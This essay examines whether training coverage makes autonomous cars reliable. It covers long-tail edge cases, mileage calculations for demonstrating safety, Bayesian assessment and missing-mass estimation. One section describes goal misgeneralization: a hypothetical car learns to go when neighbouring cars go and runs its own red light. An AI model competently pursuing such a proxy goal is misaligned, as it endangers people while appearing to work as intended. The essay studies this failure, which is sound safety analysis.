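# What the long tail of autonomous driving shows about reliability through training coverage

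## Rare situations and the idea of reliability through coverage

An autonomous car is one that software drives, using cameras and other sensors. Several companies now carry passengers in such cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The hard part is still handling rare events, such as a flooded road, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a load spilled across two lanes.

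Developers have responded to rare situations mostly with data. They record very large amounts of driving, simulate events too rare or dangerous to record, and build scenario libraries, which are catalogues of traffic situations with parameters that a tester can vary. This effort rests on coverage-based reliability, the claim that a system deserves trust because its training and tests sampled enough of the situations it will meet.

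### From sensor data to motion

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of separate programs, or modules. Suppose a cyclist is ahead of the car. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) return raw signals. The localization module combines these signals with a stored map to work out where the car is. The perception module labels the cyclist and estimates her position and speed. The prediction module forecasts her path over the next several seconds. The planning module picks a safe and comfortable trajectory around her, and the control module converts it into steering, throttle and braking.

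Engineers can test or replace one module at a time, which makes faults easier to trace. The weak point is where one module passes information to another. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception module tuned to score well at detecting objects may do little for planning. A planner that receives only labelled boxes also loses whatever else the camera recorded. Engineers who write the driving rules by hand also face a practically endless list of situations.

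End-to-end training treats driving as one learning problem. In its simplest form, imitation learning, the system receives what the sensors recorded at moment *i* (call it oᵢ) and outputs an action, and training compares this with what the human driver did (aᵢ). Training looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average error over n recorded moments:

(1/n) Σ loss(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ)

where π_θ is the driving policy, the function from observations to actions. The error signal runs backwards through the whole network, so the features it extracts from a camera image are whichever ones reduce driving error. Nobody specifies them. The average also has a consequence for rare events: a situation that makes up one sample in a million contributes about a millionth of the sum, unless developers deliberately give it more weight.

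"End-to-end" describes how a system is trained and doesn't specify its layout, according to Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, cited in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network in the 2024 version of its Full Self-Driving software, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Waymo kept separate parts and trains them together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that fuses the sensor signals, a slower vision-language model (a network that handles images and text) for scenes that need interpretation, and a decoder that turns the output of both into a trajectory. A separate validation layer checks the trajectory before the car follows it. The useful distinction is therefore whether engineers specified the intermediate steps or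 the system learned them from data, and most current systems combine the two. Engineers can read a hand-written rule, but they have to test a network to find out what rule it has learned, which is why the coverage of the training and the tests matters so much.

Even Nebot and Berrio Perez, who favour end-to-end systems, grant that a policy trained by imitation can struggle where examples are sparse or absent. Developers therefore add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts in simulation and receives rewards for outcomes such as wider safety margins. A policy's own errors can also lead it into unfamiliar situations. If it drifts slightly from what a human would have done, it can end up in a position human drivers seldom occupy, such as half across a lane line, where it has few examples of how to recover. This makes another error more likely, and Guan and colleagues describe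 how such errors compound into collisions. Replaying a recording cannot expose this problem, but a closed-loop test can, because the system's own actions change what it sees next.

### The long tail and the kinds of edge case

The long tail is the very large number of situations that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of hazard and each occurs once in ten million miles. A car would then meet one of them every thousand miles on average. A driver-assistance system can leave many of these hazards to the human, but a driverless car cannot. Its margin for error is fractions of a percent, according to the roboticist Marc Pollefeys, cited in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*.

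In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, compares severe crashes to a lottery win in reverse. A sample of a million Powerball tickets will probably contain no grand prize, because the odds of winning one are about 1 in 292 million. Anyone who estimated payoffs from that sample would miss the outcome that matters most.

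An out-of-distribution input is unlike those the training data were drawn from. Koopman illustrates this with a plot of two clusters of training points, one from dry roads and one from wet. A damp road after rain falls between the clusters, and the system may treat it arbitrarily as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road falls far outside both, so the system has no nearby data to extrapolate from. In the lottery problem, an event belongs to the distribution the developer sampled but was too rare to appear in the data, as when oil or sand makes a dry road slippery. Collecting data in new weather helps the system handle ice but does little to prepare it for oil on a dry road.

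Koopman recommends using "edge case" to mean a situation missing from or under-represented in the training data, whether or not people find it unusual. Heavy parkas in summer qualify, and so do construction vests if the training drives avoided construction zones. Usage varies, and Tech Brew reports that many robotaxi mishaps, such as trouble around school buses, do not count as edge cases because the situations are fairly common. Koopman's definition is better for judging a learned system, since what surprises people is a poor guide to what a data set contains. But he also holds that any mistake by an autonomous car, equipment defects aside, is an edge case by definition. That would make every such failure a shortage of training data, even when the system had plenty of examples and drew the wrong rule from them.

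Koopman distinguishes several ways a situation can be new. The obvious one is a novel object or event, such as an elephant in a city street or a stop sign he has seen at naval air stations that tells drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters. A familiar object can also have an unfamiliar attribute. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction zones.

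The hardest rare situations are new combinations of familiar things. Any decent data set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a stop sign's pole is fixed in the ground and a person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and go. If the pole is loose and a road worker is holding it, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The two images may differ by a few pixels where the pole meets the ground. A high-visibility jacket or a visible construction zone would help to tell them apart, but the worker may not be wearing a jacket and the zone may be round a corner.

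Thirty yes-or-no features of a scene, even if each is common, can combine in more than a billion ways. Most of these combinations make no difference to how a car should drive, and a system that has learned why a held sign differs from a fixed one doesn't need a separate example of each combination. Finding out whether a given system has learned this requires testing, because counting the objects in its training data is not enough.

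Developers can also reduce the problem by restricting where and when the car drives. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to function. These conditions include weather, geography, time of day and road features, according to the definition in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), which the British standards body takes from the engineering standard SAE J3016. In its guidance, the University of York asks developers to show that the car drives safely inside these limits, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Such limits can exclude snow, but they do much less about combinations, because the worker with the sign may be standing in a mapped street at noon in fine weather.

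### The coverage argument

In the early years of the industry, Koopman recalls, the theory was that enough data would eventually capture all the edge cases. The idea is still current. In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, put the requirement for safe unsupervised driving at roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because reality has a very long tail, as CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) reports. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

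1. Developers can sample the situations a car will meet, from road logs, simulation and scenario libraries.
2. An affordable number of samples includes the situations that matter for safety.
3. A system that does well on the samples does well on the rest.
4. Testing and monitoring find what still fails, and retraining removes it.

If all four premises hold, the car is reliable in the situations it will meet. Strength in one premise can partly make up for weakness in another. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, compares collecting edge cases to playing Pokémon and thinks it works badly because new situations keep appearing. He told Tech Brew that a 16-year-old with six hours of driving lessons can handle scenes she has never met because she can reason about them. Olson thus gives up on premise 2 and wants a much stronger premise 3. Waymo takes a similar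 approach with its vision-language model, expecting general knowledge of the world to help the car when, say, a vehicle is on fire in the road ahead.

Studies test premise 1 by comparing simulation and scenario libraries with real traffic. Waymo's own statements both support and challenge it. The company values closed-loop simulation because it produces rare events before a car meets them on the road, but it also says that driving with no human aboard reveals situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". If so, miles with a safety driver sample slightly different situations from driverless miles.

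Statistical theory is relevant to premise 2 because it can be used to estimate how many miles it takes to observe an event of a given rarity, and the total probability of kinds of event nobody has yet recorded. Koopman thinks there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases, but that safety requires catching only enough of them to leave a tolerable residual risk. He puts that point easily a decade away, if it is attainable. Mileage totals alone settle little. Carscoops reported that Tesla's cars had passed 10 billion miles with Full Self-Driving engaged while an unsupervised version still looked remote, and Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* has since described an expansion of Tesla's driverless service. Neither report is a good test of Musk's figure, because miles driven with the system on may not be the training data he had in mind.

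Two kinds of research address premise 3. Scaling studies measure how error falls as training data grow, but they usually test on data from the same source, so their results apply mainly to situations that resemble the training samples. Controlled experiments test more directly what the system learned, by changing one element of a scene and checking whether the car's action changes as it should.

Premise 4 depends on what happens after a repair. Waymo describes a process in which an automated critic flags poor driving, engineers generate examples of better behaviour as training data, and the new version must pass simulation and a safety review before release. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) makes a similar claim for tools that identify rare failures and resolve them with targeted training. Both are developers' accounts of their own methods. Koopman warns that retraining sometimes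 fails to fix the fault. He suspects, but does not claim to know, that end-to-end learning makes bad driving behaviour harder to remove. Case histories of faults and recalls are the relevant evidence, and more are becoming available. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they are not prepared for.

Crash records of whole fleets test the conclusion directly, but they test the premises only together. They are still indispensable because human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, as Understanding Robots notes, so a hundred flawless rides reveal almost nothing about serious risk. However, a good record may partly reflect a cautious choice of roads or the use of remote assistance, in which a human helps from a distance when the car is unsure what to do. Regulators ask for several kinds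 of evidence. The first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, require manufacturers to show safety through simulation, track tests and road trials, and to keep monitoring their cars after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### When a car learns the wrong rule

A system can fail premise 3 in two quite different ways, and a hypothetical car shows the difference. Its designers want it to go when the way is clear. In its training data, cars in the neighbouring lanes nearly always set off at the moment when the way becomes clear, so the movement of the neighbours predicts the right action very well. Such a cue, which predicts the right action in the training data without being the reason for it, is a shortcut. Suppose the car has in fact learned to go when its neighbours go. That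 is a proxy goal: an aim that coincides with the intended one in training and departs from it elsewhere. ("Goal" here describes a pattern in the car's behaviour and implies nothing about wanting.)

A car that has learned to go when the cars beside it go may run its own red light when the neighbouring lane gets a green arrow. It pulls out smoothly, holds its lane and keeps a proper distance from the vehicle ahead, so its driving skills are intact, but it follows the wrong rule. AI safety researchers call this goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in a new situation. If the car ran the same light because glare had hidden it, that would be a loss of competence, though the two failures may look alike to a bystander. Moving with neighbouring cars doesn't prove that a car has learned to copy them, either. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) reports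 that when a robotaxi in Austin followed three human drivers past a stopped school bus in January 2026, the trigger was a remote assistant's wrong answer.

Simple arithmetic shows why coverage may not catch the proxy. Let d be the share of training samples in which the two rules lead to different actions. The rules score the same on all other samples, so their error rates can differ by at most d. If d is one in 100,000, a car with the wrong rule can agree with the right one on 99.999 per cent of samples. Ten times as much data of the same kind contains ten times as many samples where the rules differ, but their share stays the same, and so does their weight in the average error that training minimizes. These samples may also be unreliable, since human drivers sometimes follow their neighbours too, and imitation copies human biases along with human skill. Adding data chosen because the two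 rules disagree on it would help, but a developer must first suspect the proxy to choose that data.

Chatbots and household robots also learn from finite samples, and their designers also infer from good behaviour on those samples that the systems have learned what was intended. Nebot and Berrio Perez draw the parallel with large language models, and Koopman extends his doubts about training on enough edge cases to AI in physical machines generally. Outsiders can check the results unusually well in driving, because the task has a human benchmark and crashes and recalls leave public records. Developers have also spent tens of billions of dollars on automating it. Driving is an easier case than many, because a car that cannot handle a situation can often slow down, stop and call for help. A failure of coverage under those conditions would be a bad sign for systems with wider tasks, but before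 crediting coverage with a success, researchers would have to separate its effect from that of the operating limits and the human helpers.

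## How many miles it takes to demonstrate safety

The most direct test of a driverless car is to let it drive and count what goes wrong. If a fleet drives a representative sample of the roads it will serve, it will encounter rare hazards at their natural frequency, including those nobody thought to put in a scenario library. This method requires many miles of driving, and Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many in *Driving to safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation.

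"Driving to Safety" takes its benchmark from American drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. In its basic model, the car has the same small probability F of a failure in every mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. A failure is whichever event the assessor chooses to count.

### Miles without a failure

The probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for a very small F is almost exactly e^(−Fn). To claim with confidence C that the rate is below F, the developer drives until a car with rate F would have had only a 1 − C chance of getting that far with a clean record. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

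n = −ln(1 − C) / F

To show with 95% confidence that it fails no more often than human drivers, a car has to drive almost exactly three times their average distance between failures without failing once. Human drivers average about 92 million miles per death, so the car would have to drive 275 million miles without one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

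The 95% means that a car no better than a human driver would pass the test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that a car that passes is safe, which also depends on how plausible it was before the test that the car was safe.

Demonstrating safety takes far fewer miles when the event counted is less severe. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same formula gives 3.9 million miles. For reported crashes it gives 1.6 million, which the hundred cars could drive in a month. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) therefore suggested counting crashes, since seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from being fatal. His argument works if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as human ones, at roughly one death for every 174 reported crashes, but they may not be. A car that avoids minor crashes but occasionally fails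 to see a pedestrian at speed would have a low crash rate and a high death rate, and a few million miles would be too few to reveal the high death rate.

The mileage needed depends on the human death rate used as the benchmark, which changes over time. The American rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives about 1.34 for 2022, which would lower the 275 million miles to about 224 million. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a stricter target and arrives at about 844 million miles, starting from a human rate of 1.42, requiring the car to halve it, and adding a safety factor of two. These revisions leave the order of magnitude roughly unchanged. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, worries more about which humans a company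 picks for comparison. A company can compare its car's record in easy conditions with a human average that includes hard ones, or count only the crashes for which its own car was mostly to blame.

### Miles with failures

The zero-failure figure is only a lower bound, because real fleets have crashes. If the test allows one death, the distance needed to show a death rate no higher than the human one rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and with two deaths it is about 578 million. The assessor has to decide in advance how many deaths to allow. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains why in its analysis of ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise even when no component is broken. The standard's example for automatic emergency braking uses the zero-failure formula as its stopping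 rule. If a car fails partway, the developer cannot keep driving until it passes, because the extra chances to pass would let through more than 5% of bad cars.

A developer may also want to know the rate itself. If a fleet records x failures in n miles, the estimate is x/n, and chance moves x up or down by about √x. The 95% margin of error, as a fraction of the estimate, is therefore 1.96/√x. Bringing it down to a fraction δ takes (1.96/δ)² failures, which at a true rate F means driving:

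n = (1.96/δ)² / F

Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% requires 96 recorded deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The precision depends only on the number of deaths, so a safer fleet has to drive more miles to reach the same margin.

The comparison with human drivers needs one more idea. Let F_H be the human rate and F_A the car's true, lower rate. Over n miles the expected gap is n(F_H − F_A) deaths, while chance moves the car's own count by about √(nF_A). For 95% confidence the gap must exceed 1.645 of these chance units (call this number z_C). If the expected gap is only just that large, a fleet that really is better still has only an even chance of passing, since its count is about as likely to come out above expectation as below. The chance that a better fleet passes is the power of the test. Raising it to 80% requires another 0.842 units (z_power),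 and the distance becomes:

n = F_A × ((z_C + z_power) / (F_H − F_A))²

For a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers, this gives 11.3 billion miles. Over that distance, human driving would produce about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99. Both editions of the study also give about 5 billion miles for the same comparison, which is the formula's result at 50% power. The distance grows steeply as the gap narrows, and demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Demonstrating a halved death rate would take roughly 1.1 billion, although the formula is only approximate there because the fleet's expected number of deaths is just six.

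Kalra and Paddock repeat all three calculations for the less severe events:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human, with no failures (95% confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if equal to the human rate (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
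| A 20% improvement on human drivers (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries before release. Derek Jones, a software engineer, objected on a mailing list that their test fleet of 100 cars was arbitrary, and that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that a fleet of that size is already in mass operation, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what could justify allowing it. He compared the problem to certifying an airliner. Regulators can see afterwards that most large types had few accidents, but at certification they have to judge whether a particular new type will.

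Both men have a point. Waymo's 200 million miles suggest that fleets can drive the distances in the first row of the table, but they do so while already carrying passengers.

### Older results on software

Aviation faced this problem first, with a much stricter target of about one accident in a billion hours. Under the zero-failure formula, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of flying without an accident, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much a period of safe operation should add to an assessor's existing confidence. According to Strigini's summary of the result, the flying done before an airliner was certified added almost nothing. He and Littlewood also argued that the other available evidence could not plausibly support such a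 strong claim.

If every failure rate seems equally plausible before testing, a system that has run for n hours without failure has a probability of n/(n + m) of running another m hours without failure. A system that has run for a year without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another year. After 10,000 hours of test flying without failure, the chance of a further billion hours without failure is about one in 100,000.

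Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), and they also showed that using separately written programs does not reduce the testing needed. Suppose an aircraft carries two such programs, and each fails about once in 30,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both programs fail together about once in a billion hours, and testing each one alone is feasible. But separately written programs may fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that they don't, to the accuracy required, takes as much testing as the combined system would. For cars with redundant sensors, Betschinske and colleagues likewise find that redundancy can reduce the test distance only where the channels share no cause of failure.

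Human driving causes 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 270 deaths per billion hours at 25 miles per hour. Driving is therefore a far easier target than aviation. It is close to the limit of what testing can show, so it is worth asking how far other evidence could shorten the test.

### What prior confidence buys

Developers know something about a car before they test it on public roads, and Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine that knowledge with the test results. The assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates (the prior) and updates it as the car accumulates miles. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends largely on the exact shape of the prior, and nobody can justify an exact shape.

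In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid choosing a single prior. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as a probability θ that the car's death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim and reports that level of confidence.

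Suppose the claim is that the rate is no worse than some bound p, and no deaths have occurred. The worst prior then puts all of θ exactly at the goal and the remaining 1 − θ just beyond the bound, so that the bad possibility looks as much like the good one as it can. Bayes' rule gives:

confidence = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Setting this equal to C and solving for n gives:

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

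Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles without a death would show that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, when the goal was to make it 100 times safer. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The formula gives the same figure as RAND when prior confidence is just under 50%.

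Strong prior confidence reduces the driving required by about 200 million miles, but the assessor has to be 90% sure, before the car has driven on public roads, that it is a hundred times safer than a person. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and uses no machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional means. Failure-free simulation could add to that confidence, to the extent that the simulator is trustworthy. This is reasonable for hazards that the subsystem can recognise, but less convincing where the subsystem depends on the same perception as the rest of the car, or where stopping is itself dangerous. Strigini judges that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how confident one could be beforehand.

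The method also requires many more miles after a death. With the human death rate as the goal and 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets it, the requirement is about 1.6 billion miles if there has been one death, compared with 69 million if there has been none. The prior confidence covers every rate below the goal, down to a floor that Zhao and colleagues set at one death in a quadrillion miles. The worst-case prior places that confidence at the floor, where a death is almost impossible, so a single death is strong evidence against the vehicle meeting the goal. This prior can be much more pessimistic than what anyone actually believes, and an assessor who could rule out such extremely low rates would need fewer miles.

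### Whether the miles are independent

All these formulas assume that each mile is an independent test. In a real fleet, many miles are driven under the same conditions. A storm lasts for hours, and a thousand cars with the same software passing the same junction on a sunny afternoon are not a thousand independent tests.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models dependence between runs with a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous one did. If this probability equals the ordinary failure rate, the runs are independent, and if it is higher, failures cluster. At the extreme, a system either fails every time or succeeds every time, so a long series of successes provides almost no information about its underlying failure rate. More successes can't rule out this extreme, because they would be expected there too.

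If the assessor gives even a small probability to failures clustering and cannot assume the software is fault-free, confidence under the worst-case prior first rises with failure-free running and eventually falls. In one example, 100,000 clean tests support a 99% confidence bound of 4.7 failures per 100,000 when the assessor assumes independence. A prior probability of 0.35% that failures cluster loosens the bound to one failure in ten. A few isolated failures can help because they show that the system does not follow an all-or-nothing pattern, and confidence can then rise again with further clean running.

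This doesn't show that real fleets are so strongly correlated. Salako and Zhao cite earlier work in which moderate clustering changed the bounds only a little, and their own findings agree. But ordinary testing can resemble the extreme case if the test routes happen to be easy or the monitoring method misses failures. More miles of the same kind don't rule out either problem, so an assessor needs separate evidence that neither is present.

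Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the log counts failures without recording which kind occurred, even an analysis meant to be cautious can produce claims that are too optimistic. The kind is hard to record because once the monitor has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and analysts have to reconstruct it with a model. Test miles with a safety driver have the same problem, because after every takeover someone has to judge whether the car would have crashed.

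### When the roads change

The failure rate F is an average over the situations a car meets, weighted by how often it meets them. Suppose a car fails once in ten million miles in dry weather and once in a million in heavy rain. If it drives 1% of its miles in heavy rain in one city and the rest in dry weather, its overall rate there is about 1.1 failures per ten million miles. In a city where 20% of its miles are in heavy rain, the same software has a rate of 2.8 per ten million, so a long record from the first city understates the risk in the second by a factor of more than two. *CUBICS* (2026) addresses this by estimating a separate failure probability for each type of situation instead of one pooled rate. This makes the weighting explicit but divides the data, so the estimates are weakest for the rarest situations.

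A car that has learned the wrong rule can also pass a mileage test. The hypothetical car that sets off when its neighbours do could drive hundreds of millions of miles safely in a city with few separate green arrows, and the test would be correct about that city. If the city then installed arrows at every junction, the old record would no longer describe the risk, even though the car would still be following the same rule.

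Part of a driving record can still count as evidence of safety when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers how much a car's record from autumn and winter counts towards spring and summer in the same city. The assessor states a probability that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. In the paper's example it is 90%, because adverse situations make up 9% of the summer total and 14% of the winter total. Conservative Bayesian inference then discounts the old record steeply, so that 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, because doubt about how the two sets of conditions compare remains.

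These inputs are invented, and the example goes from hard conditions to easy ones, which is the favourable direction. Its weakest step is inferring a lower failure rate from fewer adverse situations, which is valid only if the car's failures are concentrated in the situations the assessor classified as adverse.

### When the software changes

Each software update changes the car, so the miles driven before it came from a slightly different system. Koopman notes that every update, which may come weekly, potentially invalidates the experience gathered before it. To drive 275 million miles between weekly updates, a developer would need about 65,000 cars running day and night. A fleet's published mileage is normally a sum over many software versions, so the formulas above do not strictly apply to it.

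Retraining, which the coverage argument relies on, therefore weakens the statistical evidence that the retrained car is safe. Betschinske and colleagues describe the strict version under ISO 21448, in which a sufficiently serious failure during the test requires developers to modify the system and restart the test from zero.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a new version would need under a softer rule. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles that its assessor required. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all of the old miles count and the new version needs no more. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% it needs around 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. This is because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met its engineering goal, but has confidence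 in the new version only through its comparison with the old one. Driving the old version further helps at first but eventually weakens the case for the new one, because an extraordinary record makes it more credible that the old version was exceptionally safe and that the new one is less safe.

The conclusion therefore depends on whether an engineer can justify a figure like 99%. After a small correction to a hand-written module, the engineer may be able to show which behaviour the change affects. But retraining a large network can change its behaviour anywhere, and testing only the repaired fault won't detect changes elsewhere.

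One argument for carrying evidence over from one version of a system to the next is that parts of the system stay the same. If a verified safety subsystem catches most dangerous errors, the overall death rate may stay roughly constant even when the learned driver changes. Zhao and colleagues call this only a first approximation, since a different driver makes different errors for the subsystem to catch.

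Another way to reduce test mileage is to estimate separately how often a hazardous situation occurs and how likely the car is to fail in it. Multiplying the two gives the rate of the hazard. Traffic largely determines the first factor, so its estimate can remain valid after the car is updated, and only the second needs a new test. Suppose a child runs into the road once in 10,000 miles, and the developer wants at most one collision of this kind in 100 million miles. The car may then fail in at most one encounter in 10,000, and showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 encounters without a collision. Waiting for them in traffic would take 300 million miles, so the method saves mileage only if the developer can stage the encounters, simulate them or replay them from recordings. The two factors are also not fully separate, because a car's own driving affects which situations it gets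 into. And the method works only for triggers that someone has already identified. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing test mileage, including this one, and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

Developers can also point to improvement across versions. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability-growth models to 51 months of Waymo's records of human drivers taking over from the software. In the extended study a year later, they recommend using the models' forecasts for planning but argue against using them to support safety claims. Even if takeovers became less frequent across past versions, the next update can introduce a fault that none of them had.

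A more modest approach is to claim less at once. Peter Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping, in work that Salako and Muhammad summarise. The developer starts with a restricted deployment and uses its clean record to justify a prediction over a limited future period. As further safe driving tightens the prediction, the developer extends the deployment. The first miles still rest on prior confidence alone, so the initial fleet has to be small.

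## How fast unseen situations run out as data grows

The mileage calculations estimate how much driving it takes to measure a car's failure rate, assuming that the rate is fixed. In practice, developers also use their miles to lower the rate by retraining the car on situations it handled badly. How quickly this makes the car safer depends on how many separate causes contribute to the remaining risk.

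### The heavy tail ceiling

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, compared two cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles. In the first, the surprises have 100 causes, each arising once every 100 million miles. The car meets each cause about ten times during the test, and if every fix works, almost no surprises remain. In the second, there are 100,000 causes, each arising once every 100 billion miles, so the same test exposes only 1% of them. Fixing those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1.00 million miles to 1.01 million. Doubling the distance would take about 69 billion miles of testing.

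A real car would have many causes of failure, some much rarer than others. The common ones show up first, so engineers fix them first and the car improves quickly. Rare causes then make up a growing share of the remaining risk, and each further mile of testing removes less of it. Koopman calls this the heavy tail ceiling. His *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail of rare causes could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety only by test driving and fixing the failures that occur.

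That conclusion depends on whether real surprises resemble the 100 causes or the 100,000, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. The example also assumes that every repair succeeds, which makes the developers' task look easier.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A developer can get some idea of which case applies by looking for repeats. In both of Koopman's cases the car meets about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. With 100 causes, the log contains the same ones over and over. With 100,000, about 990 causes appear exactly once and only a handful appear twice. (This supposes that the engineers wait until the end of the test to fix anything.)

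Statisticians call the quantity at stake the missing mass, the probability that the next situation is of a type not yet seen in the data. If type i has probability pᵢ, it stays unseen through n independent samples with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, give the expected missing mass as the sum over all types:

E[Mₙ] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Nobody knows the pᵢ for road hazards, but the Good-Turing estimate doesn't require them. It estimates the chance that the next sample will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of samples. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Suppose a test driver logs 20 odd encounters: six double-parked vans, five cyclists on the wrong side of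 the road, four closed lanes, two loose dogs, a fallen branch, a horse and a broken traffic light. Three types appear once, so the estimated chance that the next odd encounter will be of a new type is 3/20, or 15%.

A type appears exactly once in n samples with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all types and dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, the expected missing mass after n − 1 samples, which is why the estimate works. For Koopman's car with 100,000 causes, the estimate is 990/1,000, which correctly implies that 99% of the surprises still to come will have causes the developer has never seen.

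How far to trust the estimate depends on the tail. Relative error matters for safety, because missing masses of one in a million and one in 100 million are nearly the same in absolute terms but differ by a factor of 100. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can guarantee a small relative error for every possible distribution. Good-Turing does well when the tail is heavy and can fail when it is light. For example, if each type is half as likely as the one before, only one or two types are singletons however large the sample, so the relative error doesn't shrink toward zero. With a power-law tail, singletons keep accumulating as the sample grows, and *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that Good-Turing is then close to the best any estimator can do.

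A road scene often contains several things to count, such as a horse beside a broken traffic light. *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (2019) covers this case and reaches a similar result. No estimator is reliable without some assumption about the tail, but counting the things seen exactly once works if the tail is heavy.

A harder problem for driving is deciding what counts as a type. No two camera images are identical, so if the types are fine enough, every scene is a singleton and the estimated missing mass is 100%. With coarse types, such as "pedestrian near a stop sign", the estimate soon drops to zero, and the worker holding a loose sign is counted as already seen. The estimate is therefore only as good as the choice of types, which should separate exactly those scenes that call for different driving.

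### Heavy tails and light ones

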